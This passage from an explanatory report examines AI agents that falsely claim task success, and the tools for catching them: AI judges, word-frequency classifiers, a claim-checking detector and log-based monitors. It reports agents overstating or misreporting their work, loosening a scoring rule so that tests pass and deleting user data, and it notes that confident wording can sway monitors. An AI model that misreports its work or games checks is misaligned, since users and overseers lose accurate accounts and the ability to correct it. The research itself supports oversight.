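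They have not tested such reports on readers. Quoting the decisive line makes a report easier to check, and easier checking reduced overreliance in the maze experiments. But the quote helps only if the reader can interpret it. A developer who doesn't know the linter might read "No fixes applied" as good news. If the summary links to the evidence instead, many users may never follow the link, as happened with the sources under chatbot answers.

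Developers who reward agents for avoiding false claims may get summaries that claim almost nothing. One agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places when it had missed a button. Omitting the whole claim would have removed the falsehood, but also the information about the places it had updated. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one that hedges too much. The faithful report should get the highest marks for reporting.

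### Making people stop and look

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept an AI system's answer, for example by having them decide for themselves first or wait before they see the answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would therefore probably reject the most effective ones.

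An agent's software could, for example, ask the user how many items the shopping cart should contain, then show the cart before the summary. The user who ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries could have compared their answer of three with the two items in the cart. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mention cognitive forcing as something to try with agents but did not test it.

Mitchell and colleagues, who warned of approval fatigue, also want developers to add friction, but only at strategic points. Earlier results support being selective. A constant "Verify" prompt had no significant effect on Skitka's students. In the experiment with compromised agents, alerts on suspicious outputs worked somewhat better than a warning on every response, though most people still noticed nothing.

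If users must check every report, the time they spend for each false one they find depends on how rare false reports are and how long each check takes. In the customer-service runs, about one "done" in 14 was false, so a user would open about 14 records for each false claim. At 20 seconds a record, that is less than five minutes, which seems reasonable for finding a missing refund. For code that takes ten minutes to review, it is well over two hours. Interrupting users only when a report looks doubtful would take much less of their time, but it requires a way to identify doubtful reports.

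### AI judges and word counts

The usual candidate for catching false reports is an AI judge, a language model that reads the record of an agent's work and decides whether the agent completed the task. Advani compared these judges with simpler classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples which features tend to accompany a false claim of success.

The comparison uses a score called AUROC. Suppose someone picks one false success and one real success at random, and the checker gives each a suspicion score *s*. Ignoring ties,

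AUROC = P(*s*(false success) > *s*(real success)).

A checker that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always ranks the false success as more suspicious scores 1. A checker that scores 0.65 ranks about two pairs in three correctly.

Five models served as judges, with several sets of instructions. The best score was 0.64, even though some judges received the full task requirements, which the agent had not seen.

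Confident closing language seems to have swayed the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated work that ended with a claim of success as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than work that ended with an admission of failure. Part of that gap is justified, since an admission is good evidence that the agent failed. But when Advani deleted the closing message, four of the five judges got better at telling false successes from real ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.58 to 0.64. Those four had probably been giving the message too much weight.

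The judges scored even lower on the AppWorld tasks, at 0.54 or less, but that result is weak evidence about whether they can detect failure. Every run in that test had failed, and the judges had to decide whether the agent had finished. A judge that answered "no" each time with equal confidence would have been right about every run but scored 0.5. All the judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so newer models may do better.

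The simple classifiers relied mostly on how often words and pairs of words appeared. They scored about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen during training, and a much larger neural network did no better. Advani had used set phrases to label the false successes, so a classifier might have just relearned those phrases. But hiding the 30 most important ones lowered the score by only 0.001.

A company could use a classifier to choose which reports a person should review. If it flagged the most suspicious 10 percent, it would find 72 percent of the false successes, and half its flags would be false alarms. For 1,000 reports of "done", 70 of them false, that works out roughly as follows:

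| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 50 | 20 |
| True reports | 50 | 880 |

A reviewer would open two records for each false report found, instead of 14. About one in 45 unflagged reports would be false.

The best AI judge, also flagging 10 percent of runs, found 13 percent of the false successes, hardly more than the 10 percent that random flagging would find. Its flags were right 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the classifier's, but nearly half the reported successes in the judge's test were false. If only 7 percent had been false, as in the classifier's test, about 11 percent of the judge's flags would have been right.

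The classifiers depend on vocabulary, so they do not transfer well. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on shop tasks, or the reverse, they scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Using 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new business brought one classifier's score back up to between 0.79 and 0.83. Agents' wording can also change. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both judges and classifiers in about 20 to 25 percent of cases.

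### Comparing claims with the record

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a detector that does not depend on a report's tone. It is a set of instructions for GPT-6 Astra to split a report into checkable claims, compare each with the commands, outputs and messages that came before the report, and return a verdict with the supporting evidence. In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports, it caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These rates imply that it caught about 420 unfaithful claims, missed about 60 and raised about 40 false alarms.

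The same model caught 60 percent of unfaithful claims when given a one-line request to find them, and 79 percent of its flags were right. The detailed instructions evidently helped. In one report, an agent said a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged this error, which the simpler version missed.

FaithDetector did much better than the AI judges, but the results are not directly comparable. FaithDetector used a newer model and only had to check whether the record supports a claim, which is easier than determining whether the whole task had succeeded, as the judges had to do.

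A detector that reads the record can also miss anything the record omits. If a server crashed a minute after the agent's last test, the log would contain no evidence against the claim that it was running. The detector may also flag claims that are reasonable. It flagged a claim that a standard installation command had created a file, because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed. The researchers accepted the agent's inference, since the command normally creates that file. They also caution that their labels may share errors with the detector, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

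Some consequential decisions never appear as claims in an agent's summary. An agent cleaning up old sessions might delete data the user wanted to keep, or an agent might replace a strict scoring rule with a looser one and still pass every test. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies AI monitors that look for such decisions and point the user to the evidence. A program sorts the agent's log into units, each containing a request, the agent's actions and its response, and groups the units by task. The monitor then reads the organized log and lists the choices a user should verify. Across eight models, organizing the log helped the monitors find such choices and the relevant evidence in most of the settings tested. The study did not measure whether the lists helped people make better decisions.

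### When the checker becomes another light

Users may come to trust a checker's verdict as the operators trusted the valve light. If no warning appears, they may stop checking the report themselves. Skitka's students did much the same when their aid gave no warning.

Whether a checker still helps depends on how much it catches and how much people stop catching for themselves. Let *r* be the share of false reports that the checker flags, *a* the chance that a user recognizes a flagged report as false, and *b* the chance that a user catches one without a flag. Then

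P(catch) = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

Suppose that users catch 40 percent of false reports unaided, about the rate at which the programmers recognized silent defects. With a checker, they confirm 90 percent of the false reports it flags and do not check reports it leaves unflagged, so *b* is zero. If the checker flags 72 percent of false reports, users catch 65 percent and are still better off with it. If the company moves the checker to a new line of business, where it flags only 30 percent, users catch 27 percent, fewer than they would catch unaided, and nothing on their screens shows the drop.

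Two untested display choices might reduce this risk. The software could show what the checker read, such as "Refunds on this reservation: none", instead of only a red or green mark, so that users can see what the verdict covers. It could also label unchecked claims as unchecked, because a blank space beside them could look like approval.

A direct reading of the system's state needs the same caution. The program that looks up refunds might be connected to a test database or to a copy that updates only overnight, and its wrong readings would look as authoritative as correct ones.

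A company could adapt the practice of observing each valve every two years by having staff open the records behind 100 unflagged reports each month. At the rates in Advani's runs, they would find about two false reports on average. If they found eight, the checker would probably be working less well than it did in testing. Staff would need to look at the order or bank record itself, just as the DOE standard requires staff to look at the valve itself, because the checker's log could contain the same mistake as its verdict.
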